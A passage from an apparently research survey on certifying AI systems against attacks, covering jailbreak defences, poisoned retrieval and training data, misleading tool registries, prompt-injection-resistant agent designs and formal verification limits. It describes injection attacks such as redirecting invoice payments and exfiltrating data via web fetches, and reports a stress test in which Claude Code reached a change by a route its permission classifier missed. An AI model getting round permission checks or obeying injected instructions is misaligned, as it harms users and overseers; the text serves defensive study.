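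A verifier can instead draw a box around a sentence's numerical representation, as in the competition problems about sentence classifiers. But distances between these representations depend on the network that produced them, and a box large enough to contain every paraphrase may also contain sentences that mean something different.

The assumption that attackers make only small changes also fits text poorly. Someone who alters a photograph usually wants people not to notice, but Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* that an attacker who adds gibberish to a prompt doesn't need to hide it. The addition may be longer than the original request. Researchers have therefore looked for other limits, such as the number of added tokens.

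### Erasing what the attacker added

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues proposed erase-and-check, a defence against jailbreaks in which the attacker adds at most d tokens of any kind to a harmful request. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible additions of 20 tokens, far too many to test.

Erase-and-check defends against tokens added to a harmful prompt by checking versions of the prompt with tokens removed. For additions at the end, a safety filter checks the whole prompt, then the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on until d tokens have been removed. The system rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version as harmful. If the attacker added at most d tokens, one of these versions is exactly the original request, so the system is certain to reject the attack whenever the filter flags that request. CertVLA's masks work similarly, since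 at least one of them must hide the patch.

The certified detection rate is the filter's detection rate on unaltered harmful requests. It was 92% with Llama 2, a general language model, as the filter, and 100% on 120 test requests with DistilBERT, a much smaller model trained for the task. With up to 20 tokens erased, the Llama 2 version accepted 97% of safe prompts and the DistilBERT version accepted 98%.

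The proof also works for a block of tokens inserted anywhere and for single tokens scattered through the prompt, but the number of versions to check grows quickly. Covering up to 20 tokens added at the end takes 21 checks, while covering up to six scattered additions in a 40-token prompt takes about 4.6 million. In tests of scattered additions, the average time per safe prompt rose from 0.3 seconds with two erased tokens to 28 seconds with six, even with DistilBERT.

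More checks also bring more false alarms, because a safe prompt has to pass all of them. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 21 checks would reject about 2% of safe prompts, and millions of checks would reject practically all of them. The actual checks aren't independent, and DistilBERT did much better than this estimate because its training included shortened safe prompts. But Llama 2's accuracy on safe prompts fell faster when the added block could be anywhere in the prompt.

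This certificate transfers poorly to agents. An attacker can rewrite a request instead of adding to it, which puts the attack outside the perturbation set. An injected instruction, such as a request to pay an invoice, may also look harmless by itself, so the filter doesn't flag it.

The guarantee also covers only harmful prompts disguised as safe ones, not safe prompts altered to look harmful. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues argue that users have no reason to get their own requests rejected. But in prompt injection the attacker is someone other than the user, and might add harmful-looking text to a web page to stop the agent from using it.

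### Scrambling the prompt and taking a vote

SmoothLLM, which Alexander Robey and colleagues also introduced in 2023, adapts randomized smoothing to jailbreaks. It makes several copies of a prompt, replaces some randomly chosen characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. A majority vote across the responses decides whether the attack has worked, and the system returns a response that agrees with the vote. This helps because many jailbreaks end in a string of characters found by automated search, and changing a few of those characters often stops the attack from working.

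Gaussian smoothing limits how far an attack can shift any classifier's votes. SmoothLLM's guarantee instead depends on the attack's added string always failing once at least k of its characters have changed.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on two models with 7 billion parameters and found that it rarely holds. As more characters changed, attacks succeeded less and less often, but the success rate levelled off above zero. For one type of attack on Llama 2, they fitted the curve

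success rate ≈ 0.292e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

They therefore assume that the attack succeeds with probability at most ε, rather than always failing, once at least k characters of the added string have changed.

In their worked example, a prompt has 240 characters, of which the attacker added 100, and SmoothLLM replaces 24 at random. They accept a risk of ε = 0.05. The fitted curve first falls below that level at k = 6, so they use 6 as the threshold. The chance that at least six of the 24 replacements land in the attacker's string is 97.8%. Each copy therefore defeats the attack with probability at least 0.978 × 0.95, or about 0.93. With ten copies, the vote defeats it more than 99.9% of the time.

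The choice of k is the weak point because it comes from measurements of known attacks. A new attack might be less fragile, especially if it is written in ordinary language that survives a few typos. Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that PAIR, an attack that uses another language model to rewrite the request, would need a larger k for the same ε. They also assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the random copies.

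Another problem is that the curve averages the success rate across many attacks, but the theorem requires the limit to hold for the particular string used in the attack. If one string in 20 survived every change and the others never did, the average would also be 5%, but the vote would fail against that one string every time, however many copies it used.

### Outvoting corrupted passages

Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers from the best matches found by searching a collection of documents. A single planted passage can hijack the answer. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) assume a limit only on the number of planted passages. The attacker knows everything about the defence, can write anything in the passages, including injected instructions, and can choose where they rank in the results.

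The RobustRAG system normally has the model answer from each passage separately, so a planted passage can affect only one answer. For multiple-choice questions, it then takes a vote among the answers. Suppose one of ten passages is planted, and the nine clean ones give five votes to A, three to B, and one abstention. The planted passage can raise B to four votes at most, so A still wins. A is certain to win whenever its lead among the clean passages is larger than the number of planted ones.

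Free-text answers are harder to count, because the same answer can be worded differently, as with "Everest" and "The highest mountain is Mount Everest". RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, keeps those that appear in enough answers, and has the model write a final answer from the keywords alone. In the short-answer tests, when all ten passages produced an answer, a keyword had to appear in at least two of those answers to be kept.

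With one planted passage, a keyword in two or more clean answers always survives. The planted passage can add only one to a keyword's count, so a keyword in no clean answer is always dropped. The attacker can therefore control only whether the keywords in exactly one clean answer are kept. The certification procedure generates the final answer for every combination of these keywords and takes the worst. If there are too many combinations, it gives no guarantee.

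With one planted passage in ten, RobustRAG achieved certified accuracies of 69% to 71% on multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% on short-answer questions. Without an attack, its accuracy was 78% to 81% and 53% to 71%, respectively. These figures come from two models with 7 billion parameters and 100 questions per dataset. When tests increased the number of planted passages to five in ten, certified accuracy fell to zero because the clean passages no longer outnumbered them.

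This certificate covers prompt injection because it holds for any text in the planted passage. But it needs several independent sources that answer the same question, and an agent that opens one email from a supplier has no other sources to outvote it. The procedure also starts from passages known to be clean and a known correct answer, so it measures reliability on a test set and doesn't certify each answer as the system gives it.

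RobustRAG loses information when it reduces answers to keywords. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) keeps whole documents instead. It gets a separate answer from each document, uses a second model to find which answers contradict each other, and selects the largest set of documents with no contradictions. It breaks ties in favor of higher-ranked documents.

If at most a fifth of the documents are corrupted and the contradiction detector's error rates are low enough, the probability that the selected set contains no corrupted documents approaches 1 as the number of documents grows. But the permitted error rate shrinks as documents are added. With eight clean documents, the detector must wrongly report a contradiction between two clean answers less than 6.25% of the time. With 80, the limit is below 0.63%. The detector also has to catch most contradictions between clean and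 corrupted answers, even though the attacker influences the corrupted ones.

Two methods from 2026 have weaker guarantees. In *PRA-RAG*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) represent groups of passages as points in space and select a group near the centre of the majority. They prove a limit on how far planted passages can move the selected point, but a shift within that limit could still change the final answer. Their main results, 71% accuracy and a 1% attack success rate with a fifth of the passages poisoned, were measured against known attacks. They focus on false information and don't address prompt injection.

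In *RAGSentinel*, Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) measure how each document shifts the internal state of a separate network, then remove the outliers. They prove that this removes every poisoned document if most documents are clean and the poisoned ones are far enough from the clean ones in the network's representation. The second condition assumes much of what the defence needs to establish. They acknowledge that not every false document will meet it.

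### Poisoned training data and tool calls

Voting can also protect an agent against corrupted training data. Ghitu and Wicker consider an attacker who may change, add or remove up to a fixed number of training examples in any way. They divide the data into separate parts, train one model on each, and let the models vote on the output. Each corrupted example affects only one model, so it can change only one vote.

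If the winning output leads the runner-up by at least 2k + 1 votes, k corrupted examples cannot change the result. The factor of two appears because a corrupted model can move a vote from the winner to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. With 400 votes to 60, the result is safe against up to 169 corrupted examples.

Longer text often doesn't need a guarantee for every word. Ghitu and Wicker therefore distinguish stability, meaning that no token changes, from validity, meaning that the attacker can't produce a particular harmful output. To certify validity, they calculate the fewest votes an attacker would have to change to make that output win.

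They tested this on tool calls by dividing 50,000 training examples into 500 parts and fine-tuning a copy of a one-billion-parameter model on each part. In the median test case, an attacker would have to corrupt at least 249 examples, about 0.5% of the data, to make the system issue a different valid call. The highest possible value for this minimum is 250, so nearly all the models agreed in at least half the cases.

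The system called the right tool in 67% of cases, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning, so the call that the certificate protects from being changed is often wrong. All 500 copies start from the same pretrained model, so the vote offers no protection if an attacker has corrupted that model's earlier training.

Running the 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per query, compared with 0.3 seconds for the original model. Running the models in parallel on enough processors could remove the delay, but not the extra computation. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the system about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median guarantee fell to 163 examples.

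Ghitu and Wicker obtain stronger guarantees for conversations by counting an attack as successful only if the model still gives the harmful answer after follow-up questions such as "Are you sure?" That definition doesn't suit an agent whose first wrong call transfers money before any follow-up question. They also state that their certificates don't cover attacks through prompts, so an agent with a perfect score on their test could still follow hostile instructions in an email.

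### Measuring fragility with LLMCert-T

An agent may choose its tools by name and description from a public registry where anyone can publish, which gives strangers another way to influence it. Yeon and colleagues built LLMCert-T to measure how often an agent chooses a suitable tool when the registry contains misleading ones. They define a random process that generates misleading tools and calculate a statistical bound on the agent's success rate under that process. The bound doesn't cover every possible description.

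The main tests start with 300 ordinary tools. For each request, a search program picks a shortlist of ten, and a language model selects one of them. Each trial has ten rounds:

1. A second language model writes five new tools, taking into account what the agent selected in the previous round.
2. A program makes them more convincing. It copies the input format of a genuine tool, replaces some letters with lookalikes, and adds labels such as "[official]" or "v2".
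3. The new tools replace those added in the previous round.
4. The search program makes a new shortlist, and the agent selects a tool for the same request.

A trial counts as a success only if the agent selects a suitable tool in all ten rounds. Yeon and colleagues ran 1,000 trials for each test and used the Clopper–Pearson method to calculate an upper bound on the true success rate with 95% confidence. The bound is the rate at which the observed number of successes, or fewer, would occur only 5% of the time. For example, 179 successes give a bound of about 0.20.

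Without misleading tools, the four agents tested chose a suitable tool 71% to 77% of the time. In the two hardest tests, the upper bound fell to about 0.20. The table gives the bounds for one agent, based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The last column shows the highest bound with any of five defences.

| What the added tools do | One round | Ten rounds | Ten rounds, best defence |
|---|---|---|---|
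| Look more official than suitable tools | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Crowd the shortlist with near-duplicates | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Ask for administrator rights | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Contain warnings that make the agent refuse | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Do a related but different task | – | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The drop from above 0.70 to 0.20 overstates the effect of the misleading tools, because the first figure is for a single selection and the second is for ten correct selections in a row. The one-round bounds of 0.50 and 0.55 are a fairer comparison. Repetition alone can't explain the rest of the drop, because the agent also had to succeed ten times in a row in the three milder tests, where the bounds stayed between 0.65 and 0.75.

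Much of the damage came from the process adapting to the agent's choices. When it wrote new official-looking tools without seeing what the agent had selected, the ten-round bound was 0.37 instead of 0.20. Near-duplicates pushed the suitable tool off the shortlist in 21% of trials after one round and 89% after ten. Even when Yeon and colleagues made sure the shortlist always included a suitable tool, the bound in the test with official-looking tools rose only to 0.43, so a better search program wouldn't solve the whole problem.

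None of the five defences raised the bound above 0.50 in the two hardest tests. The gap also remained when the process took the defence into account. Another language model helped judge whether each selection was suitable, and its verdicts matched human judgements in 93% of a sample of 200. Correcting the errors found in that sample would move the bounds in the hardest tests by at most 0.05. The agents' models had 4 to 14 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to today's leading models.

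These results prove that the agents are fragile under the chosen process, but they can't prove that an agent is safe, because even a high upper bound, such as 0.75, is compatible with a true success rate of 0.10. A lower bound would be more useful, but it would still cover only tools written by this process, while an attacker can write any tool that passes the registry's checks. For example, the process adds only five tools at a time, too few to fill the ten-place shortlist, but Jawad and Brunel (2026) show in *ToolFlood* that an attacker who publishes many tools can push every legitimate one off the list.

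## Can software around the model carry the guarantee?

Software around a language model can provide some guarantees that nobody knows how to prove about the model itself. The model may propose any action, including one requested in a stranger's email, but an ordinary program controls which proposals take effect. That program can be small enough to analyse, and its rules hold whatever the model proposes. However, a proof about the program covers only those rules, and it gives little assurance if the agent can act without going through the program.

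### Shielding

Researchers in reinforcement learning call such a program a shield, a term from a 2018 paper by Alshiekh and colleagues. The designer writes a safety rule and a simplified model of the environment, then computes which actions in each state leave the agent able to keep obeying the rule. While the agent runs, the shield lets those actions through and replaces any others.

The braking car's gate works this way if it brakes whenever it doesn't let the car continue. It lets the car continue only when the distance reading is at least 13 m. The car would stop in time whatever the size of the policy network, even if an attacker had trained it, because the proof depends only on the gate's rule, the limit on sensor error and the car's motion.

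Language agents have no equations of motion, so their designers mostly use information-flow control instead, which restricts what each piece of data can influence and where it can go.

### Fixing the plan before reading anything

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, think it unlikely that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current kinds of language models. They therefore describe six patterns for building less general agents. In these designs, once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

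| Pattern | Restriction | What injected text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing through tool results, since the model doesn't read them |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads untrusted data | Change the contents of those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns, for example, only yes or no | Cause a wrong answer about its own document |
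| Dual LLM | The model with tools never sees untrusted text; a second model without tools reads it and stores the results in variables | Corrupt the stored values |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and sends untrusted text to models without tools | Corrupt the values the program handles |
| Context-minimization | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the step before the deletion, such as a database query |

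Suppose a user asks an agent to send today's schedule to their boss. Under code-then-execute, the model writes a three-line program that reads the calendar, has a second model format the entries, and emails the result to the boss's address. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can't add a recipient or a fourth step, but it can still rewrite the whole email. The guarantee therefore covers who receives the email but not whether its contents are true.

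CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, follows this pattern. The model that writes the program receives the user's request but none of the untrusted data. Each value carries a tag recording its source, and the system checks the tags against a policy before it makes a tool call. A policy might forbid sending the contents of a private file to an address that came from a web page. FIDES, another system of this kind, labels data by how trustworthy and how confidential it is.

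These designs are poorly suited to tasks where the agent must read something before it knows what to do. For example, an agent told to follow the instructions in a landlord's email can't plan its actions until the email has been read. A plan can include branches, such as booking a table only if the restaurant has space, but they must be written before the agent reads the restaurant's reply. The reply then determines which branch runs, so untrusted text still influences the agent's actions, within the limits set by the plan.

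Agents that serve a series of requests raise another difficulty, because a file saved during one task may contain a stranger's text that the agent reads during the next. *SPA* (2026) applies plan-first information-flow control to such agents. It also introduces a version of AgentDojo (a standard set of agent tasks for testing prompt injection) with several requests per session.

### Rules about where a value came from

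*PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a payment rule under which the agent may take the amount from an invoice, but only the user or whoever deployed the agent can choose the recipient. Suppose a user wants an invoice paid into account B, but the invoice contains an instruction to send the money to account C. A transfer to C would break the rule, however persuasive the invoice is.

The rule is harder to apply when the user says only "pay this month's invoices". People who ask for that usually expect the agent to find the account numbers in the invoices. Under this rule, it couldn't pay any invoices without a trusted list of suppliers' accounts, which someone would have to keep up to date.

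PROVISO is a trained controller that doesn't itself enforce the rule. It compares the proposed action with an alternative, such as a refusal, and chooses the one with the higher estimated value. In tests on four security tasks, no competing defence did better on both security and usefulness. Its decisions are still learned predictions, so an attacker may be able to find an input that misleads it.

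A gate that enforces its rules can still fail if the rules are incomplete. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) describes a system in which the model proposes an action in a fixed format, and the proof checker Lean verifies that the action meets stated conditions before a small program carries it out. In a test with a sandboxed file system, this gate blocked 67% of injected unsafe actions, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden patterns. It didn't block any legitimate deletions or similar operations.

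The target was 95%. Lean correctly verified that the actions that got through satisfied every written condition. The log showed which conditions needed extending, but only for attacks in the test.

### Comparing an agent with one that ignores injections

Noninterference, as defined earlier for agents, means that untrusted data cannot influence an agent's actions. Security researchers also use the term for a requirement that nothing an outsider receives depends on the user's private data, whatever the outsider sends. A calendar assistant that answers meeting requests with the user's free times violates this requirement even when it works as intended. The usual remedy is to list what the agent may release, but someone has to write a new list for each task.

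*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) replaces the list with a comparison to a reference agent, which follows the same plan under the same gate but whose model never obeys anything it reads. The real agent is relatively secure if, whenever an attacker can tell two possible values of the user's data apart by sending messages to the real agent, the attacker could also tell them apart by sending some message to the reference agent.

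An email that says "send your calendar" does no harm by this standard, because a genuine meeting request would get the same reply. An email that says "also include the reset code" does harm, because no message would make the reference agent reveal the code.

Dongol's main theorem is that every plan is relatively secure if, at the first untrusted read, the gate disables all the tools an injection could call and never restores them. For example, suppose an agent looks up the user's account number, opens an email and summarises it. The email contains an instruction to fetch a web address that includes the account number, which would send the number to the attacker's server. If the gate disables web access as the agent opens the email, the model can still try to follow the instruction, but the fetch won't run. The theorem holds regardless of which texts the model mistakes for instructions. The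 proof is part of a computer-checked development of about 31,600 lines, which also contains verdicts on 25 small example agents.

Disabling the email tool only after the agent has opened the email and read a secret leaves time for an injected message to go out first. Disabling it earlier stops the agent from replying to the email it has read. The definition doesn't count this loss because the reference agent has the same gate, so even an agent that can do nothing is relatively secure.

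A user's approval can restore some of the lost usefulness, but its safety depends on what the user approves. If Alice approves the next use of the email tool, an injected call can use up her approval to send her private data, and the gate then blocks her own reply. If she approves the exact message, an injection can send only that message. An attacker who measures timing can still learn a little, because the injected call sends the approved reply one step early when the private data happens to be identical to it.

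Dongol makes some assumptions that a real attacker might get around:

- The model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance, which can't depend on the secrets or on what the gate has refused.
- Each injection makes a single tool call. An injected program that could overwrite the plan's variables might put a secret into a message that the agent was going to send anyway.
- The attacker compares only runs in which the same number of messages arrives between one untrusted read and the next. A secret that changes how many messages arrive can therefore escape notice.

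Relative security also depends on which secrets an attacker can distinguish, not on how much leaks at once. Suppose the reference agent lets a stranger guess a password once and says whether the guess was right. The stranger can distinguish any two passwords by guessing one of them, so an injection that reveals the whole password still satisfies the definition. A stricter version rules this out by requiring that the reference agent's inputs not depend on the secret.

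The framework covers only information leaks. An injection can make an agent pay a stranger without revealing anything, so stopping the invoice attack requires a separate rule about recipients.

### Authorizing an action when the data may be wrong

An authorization gate with perfect rules can still approve the wrong action if it reads a stale or mislabelled record. CAGE, the gate of Delattre and colleagues, approves an action only if it would be safe for every record that could plausibly be the correct one, given the record observed.

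In their main example, a tool returns a record with the source "credit check" and a risk score of 0.46, and the agent proposes to approve a transaction. The rules allow approval for scores up to 0.60 from a credit check, but only up to 0.52 from a sanctions screen, which looks for people and firms under legal restrictions. The source label may be out of date, and the current score may differ from the recorded one by up to 0.10 in either direction.

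1. If only the score is wrong, it is at most 0.56. This is below 0.60, so approval is safe.
2. If only the label is wrong, the score is still 0.46. This is below 0.52, so approval is again safe.
3. If both are wrong, the score may be 0.56 under a limit of 0.52, and approval breaks the rules.

A gate that certified the label and the score separately would approve the transaction, because both checks would pass. This illustrates the non-composition theorem, that two valid certificates, each for one kind of error, don't imply a certificate for both errors together. Here the problem affects every score above 0.42 and up to 0.50. At 0.42 or below, approval is safe even if both errors occur. Above 0.50, the check on the score alone fails. In general, if the two limits differ by Δ and the score can drift by ε, the width of the affected range is the smaller of Δ and ε. In the example, Δ is 0.08 and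 ε is 0.10, so the width is 0.08.

CAGE avoids the problem by checking the combinations directly. It lists every label that one error could have turned into the observed one, and for each it tests the whole range of possible scores. This is practical because the records are short and have few plausible labels, with 8 to 18 alternatives to check in the tests. For a rule that a weighted sum w·x of the numbers in a record must not exceed b, the test is

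w·x + ε‖w‖ ≤ b,

where ‖w‖ is the L2 length of the weights. With a single score and a weight of 1, this is the addition of 0.46 and 0.10 from the example. The test is exact for rules of this form, so the gate refuses an action only if some permitted combination of errors would make it unsafe.

Checking exact rules takes less than a microsecond, while the language model takes about 2.5 seconds to write its proposal. The larger burden comes from decisions that go to a person. On ordinary traffic, the exact version cleared 57% of decisions on a dataset of real payment transactions and 46% on measurements from cloud servers. Delattre and colleagues wrote the rules for these tests themselves.

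CAGE was also tested on an external set of rules, the income limits for French social housing, which vary by zone. The test used 1,773 generated cases that were safe if either the zone or the income was wrong, but unsafe if both were. A gate that checked only the observed record approved all of them, and CAGE approved none. The paper's searches found no documented case in a deployed agent system, so how often this happens in practice is unknown.

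When nobody can write the rules down, CAGE can instead certify a trained gate, either by limiting how fast the network's output can change or by randomized smoothing. In a test on real fraud labels, the version with a limited rate of change certified 72% of legitimate transactions. Under attacks within the permitted errors, it also approved 41% of fraudulent ones, not much better than a comparable gate with no certificate, which approved roughly 48%. Its certificates were still valid, because they guaranteed only that the network's answer would stay the same, whether or not it was correct. The smoothed version approved only 4.4% of the fraud but certified just 40% of the legitimate transactions.

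The certificate also depends on fresh data. The permitted drift of 0.10 was no longer realistic once a payment record was about 10 seconds old. As the tests allowed older records, the share of wrong approvals rose from 1.8% to 7.1%. None of these approvals contradicted a certificate, because the errors in the data were now outside the perturbation set. Delattre and colleagues recommend recomputing the values at the moment of decision.

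CAGE's gate doesn't read free text, so an injected instruction can't change its decision on a given action and record. The instruction can still lead the agent to propose a different action that the rules allow. The certificate covers one authorization decision, not the choice of tool, resistance to prompt injection or execution over several steps. Ten approvals that each follow the rules could add up to a loss that the rules don't account for. CaMeL addresses a different part of the problem, and in a comparison of the two, each system blocked an attack that the other let through.

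### Proving the wrapper's own code

All these guarantees assume that the program around the model works as described and that the agent can't get past it. Dongol lists seven conditions for a real system, including that every tool call and every untrusted read goes through the gate, and that starting a new session erases everything the model retained from the old one. An agent with a browser that the gate doesn't control fails the first of these two. Delattre and colleagues cite a stress test of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which found that the agent could sometimes make the same change through a route that its permission classifier didn't check.

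Formal software verification addresses errors in the program itself, but it used to be too expensive for most projects. Experts spent years proving that the roughly 8,700 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, do exactly what their specification says. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), its model Claude has now proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem.

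*Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes proofs about 239 small test programs that feed data into the libraries. The proofs show that, for inputs under 64 MB, each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They assume a mathematical model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor, a design much less common in practice than x86. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a computer-checked proof covering the behaviour of a complete x86 program running on Linux. An advantage of proofs about compiled code is that they don't require trusting the compiler.

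For an agent's gate, a proof like Anthropic's would rule out attacks that use malformed data to crash it or corrupt its memory. It wouldn't show that the gate enforces its rules, since a gate that approves every payment could still be free of crashes and memory corruption. Showing that would take a proof like seL4's, and someone would first have to specify what the gate should do.

AI can help write that specification, but it can also get it wrong. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a case involving real wrapper code. The head of Claude Code had Claude Opus 5.5 translate the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, into formal languages and look for errors. This produced 16 sets of fixes for bugs and timing problems. Tolmach and Klaus point out that finding bugs this way doesn't prove the remaining code is correct, because the proofs apply only to the AI's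 translation. If the translation leaves out an error-handling path, a proof can succeed even though the real program fails there.

In one benchmark, Claude had to describe how the database Etcd keeps its copies consistent. It essentially reproduced the description from the original research paper on the algorithm. Its answer passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but about 46% for agreement with the program.

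The formal statement to be proved can also misrepresent the intended claim. In another of their examples, an AI system had to formalise the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The right answer is 45.) It declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the formal claim was true only because its condition never holds. A gate's specification could fail in the same way, for example by requiring safety only for requests that never occur.

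Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating code with a fixed set of rules instead of a language model, since correcting one faulty rule corrects every translation that used it. It takes less work to run the program and its formal model on the same randomly generated inputs and compare the results. This can expose a bad translation, but it can't show that the specification describes the right behavior.

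## How much computation does certification need?

The computation needed for certification ranges from less than a microsecond, for a gate that checks exact rules, to more than a thousand GPU-hours, for the proof about the simulated braking car. Better software will reduce the computation in some cases, but under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no method can be both exact and fast for every network.

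### Exact verification

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that searching a ReLU network for an input that violates a property is NP-complete. Checking a proposed violation takes only one run of the network, but a fast way to find violations would also give fast ways to solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows one.

They showed this by turning a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. Each clause of the puzzle lists three conditions, at least one of which must hold. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the clause "a or b or not c" becomes

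1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c))).

This is 0 if a and b are false and c is true, and 1 otherwise. The network sums the results for all n clauses, so its output reaches n only if some assignment satisfies every clause. A verifier that can determine whether the output ever reaches n can therefore solve the puzzle.

A network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, which a puzzle doesn't allow. Katz and colleagues added neurons to exclude these values, but the neurons still allow ½. This is easy to fix because two ReLUs can compute |x − ½|, which equals ½ only if x is 0 or 1. Other researchers have since corrected some issues in the original proof, according to Schilling and Zimmermann's *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024).

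*Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verification is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. It is easier when the network has few inputs. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear on each, so a verifier can check the regions one at a time. A hidden layer of 100 neurons creates at most about 5,000 regions with two inputs, but up to about 2 × 10¹³ with ten.

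Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that, if 3-SAT takes exponential time, no exact method can do fundamentally better than this enumeration in the worst case. Their proof converts the problem of finding k points in a graph that are all linked to one another into a question about a network whose number of inputs is proportional to k. Under the same assumption, the time needed to solve the graph problem grows like the size of the graph raised to a power proportional to k, so worst-case verification time grows the same way. Approximating the network's largest output to within any constant factor is also NP-hard, because even a rough approximation would show whether the output can rise above zero.

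*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that adding a little random noise to a network's weights doesn't make verification easy in general, so the hard cases don't all depend on finely tuned weights. The proof builds networks from hard logic puzzles with m clauses, in which either every clause can hold at once or at least a tenth must fail. The network's largest output is at least m/60 above a threshold in one case and at least m/60 below it in the other. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 on every weight typically shifts the output by no more than 0.009m, about half that margin, so the noise almost never changes which side of the threshold it falls on. A verifier that was fast on noisy networks would therefore solve the original puzzles quickly too.

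These theorems describe the worst case, and trained networks can be much easier to verify. The 300 neurons of an aircraft collision-avoidance network have about 10⁹⁰ on/off combinations, yet the verifier α,β-CROWN resolves many queries about these networks in two seconds.

### Why fast bounds are often loose

Linear relaxation avoids the exponential search, but there are simple functions it can't bound exactly. One way to compute the larger of two numbers is

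max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y).

If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, then x − y lies between −1 and 1, and the upper line for the ReLU is (x − y + 1)/2. Adding y gives an upper bound of (x + y + 1)/2 on max(x, y), which reaches 1.5 even though the true maximum is 1. Rewriting the function as (x + y + |x − y|)/2 gives the same 1.5. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) proved in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that, however the function is written, any ReLU network that computes max(x, y) has some range of inputs on which every relaxation that treats neurons separately gives a loose bound.

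The looseness also matters for trained networks. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best possible bounds of this type for image classifiers. These bounds barely narrowed the gap between what attacks could break and what faster relaxations could prove.

A verifier can get tighter bounds by treating several neurons together, but *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) proves that even this isn't always enough. In the paper's example, a layer with two neurons can output (2, 0) or (0, 2) but never (1, 1). A convex set that contains the first two points must also contain the third, which lies halfway between them. The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is 0 at (1, 1) but at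 least 1 at every point the layer can reach. The relaxation therefore can't prove a lower bound above 0. The error can be arbitrarily large in other networks, and treating any fixed number of layers together doesn't remove it.

Mao and colleagues also proved that exact bounds are possible if the verifier splits the inputs into suitable pieces or adds suitable neurons to the network without changing the function it computes. Branch and bound uses splitting, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

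### Smoothing and the number of pixels

Smoothing doesn't require searching the network, but its L∞ guarantees shrink as images get larger. A change of ε to each of d pixel values has an L2 size of ε√d, so an L2 radius of R covers L∞ changes only up to R/√d. With σ = 1 and 100,000 noisy copies, the largest possible L∞ radius is about 17.5/255 for a 32 × 32 colour image, but only 2.5/255 for a 224 × 224 one.

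Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* that the radius shrinks at least this fast for any noise that is continuous, symmetric and independent for each pixel. The noise typically changes the sum of the pixels by about σ√d, while an attacker who raises every pixel by ε raises that sum by εd. A classifier that uses only the sum can therefore change its answer once ε reaches a small multiple of σ/√d. The certificate has to hold for every classifier with the same vote shares, including this one.

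*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) extended the limit to every noise distribution. To guarantee a fixed L∞ radius for all classifiers, the noise on 99% of pixels has to grow in proportion to √d, eventually hiding the picture.

*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) quotes a limit on the L2 radius that also contains 1/√d, multiplied by a typical length of the noise. For Gaussian noise with a fixed σ, that length grows in proportion to √d, so the two factors cancel and the limit does not shrink as images get larger.

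For a smoothed policy, changes to pixels across all time steps count towards a single L2 budget. If an attacker can change each of d values by ε in each of T frames, that budget is ε√(dT). With 84 × 84 greyscale frames, changes of 1/255 and 100 steps, it is 3.3. If the smoothing noise has standard deviation σ = 0.2, this is about 16σ, far too large for a useful guarantee.

### A network in a loop

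No algorithm can decide for every neural network controller whether it will ever reach a given set of states. Schilling and Zimmermann proved this even for an environment that only feeds the network's output back as its next input.

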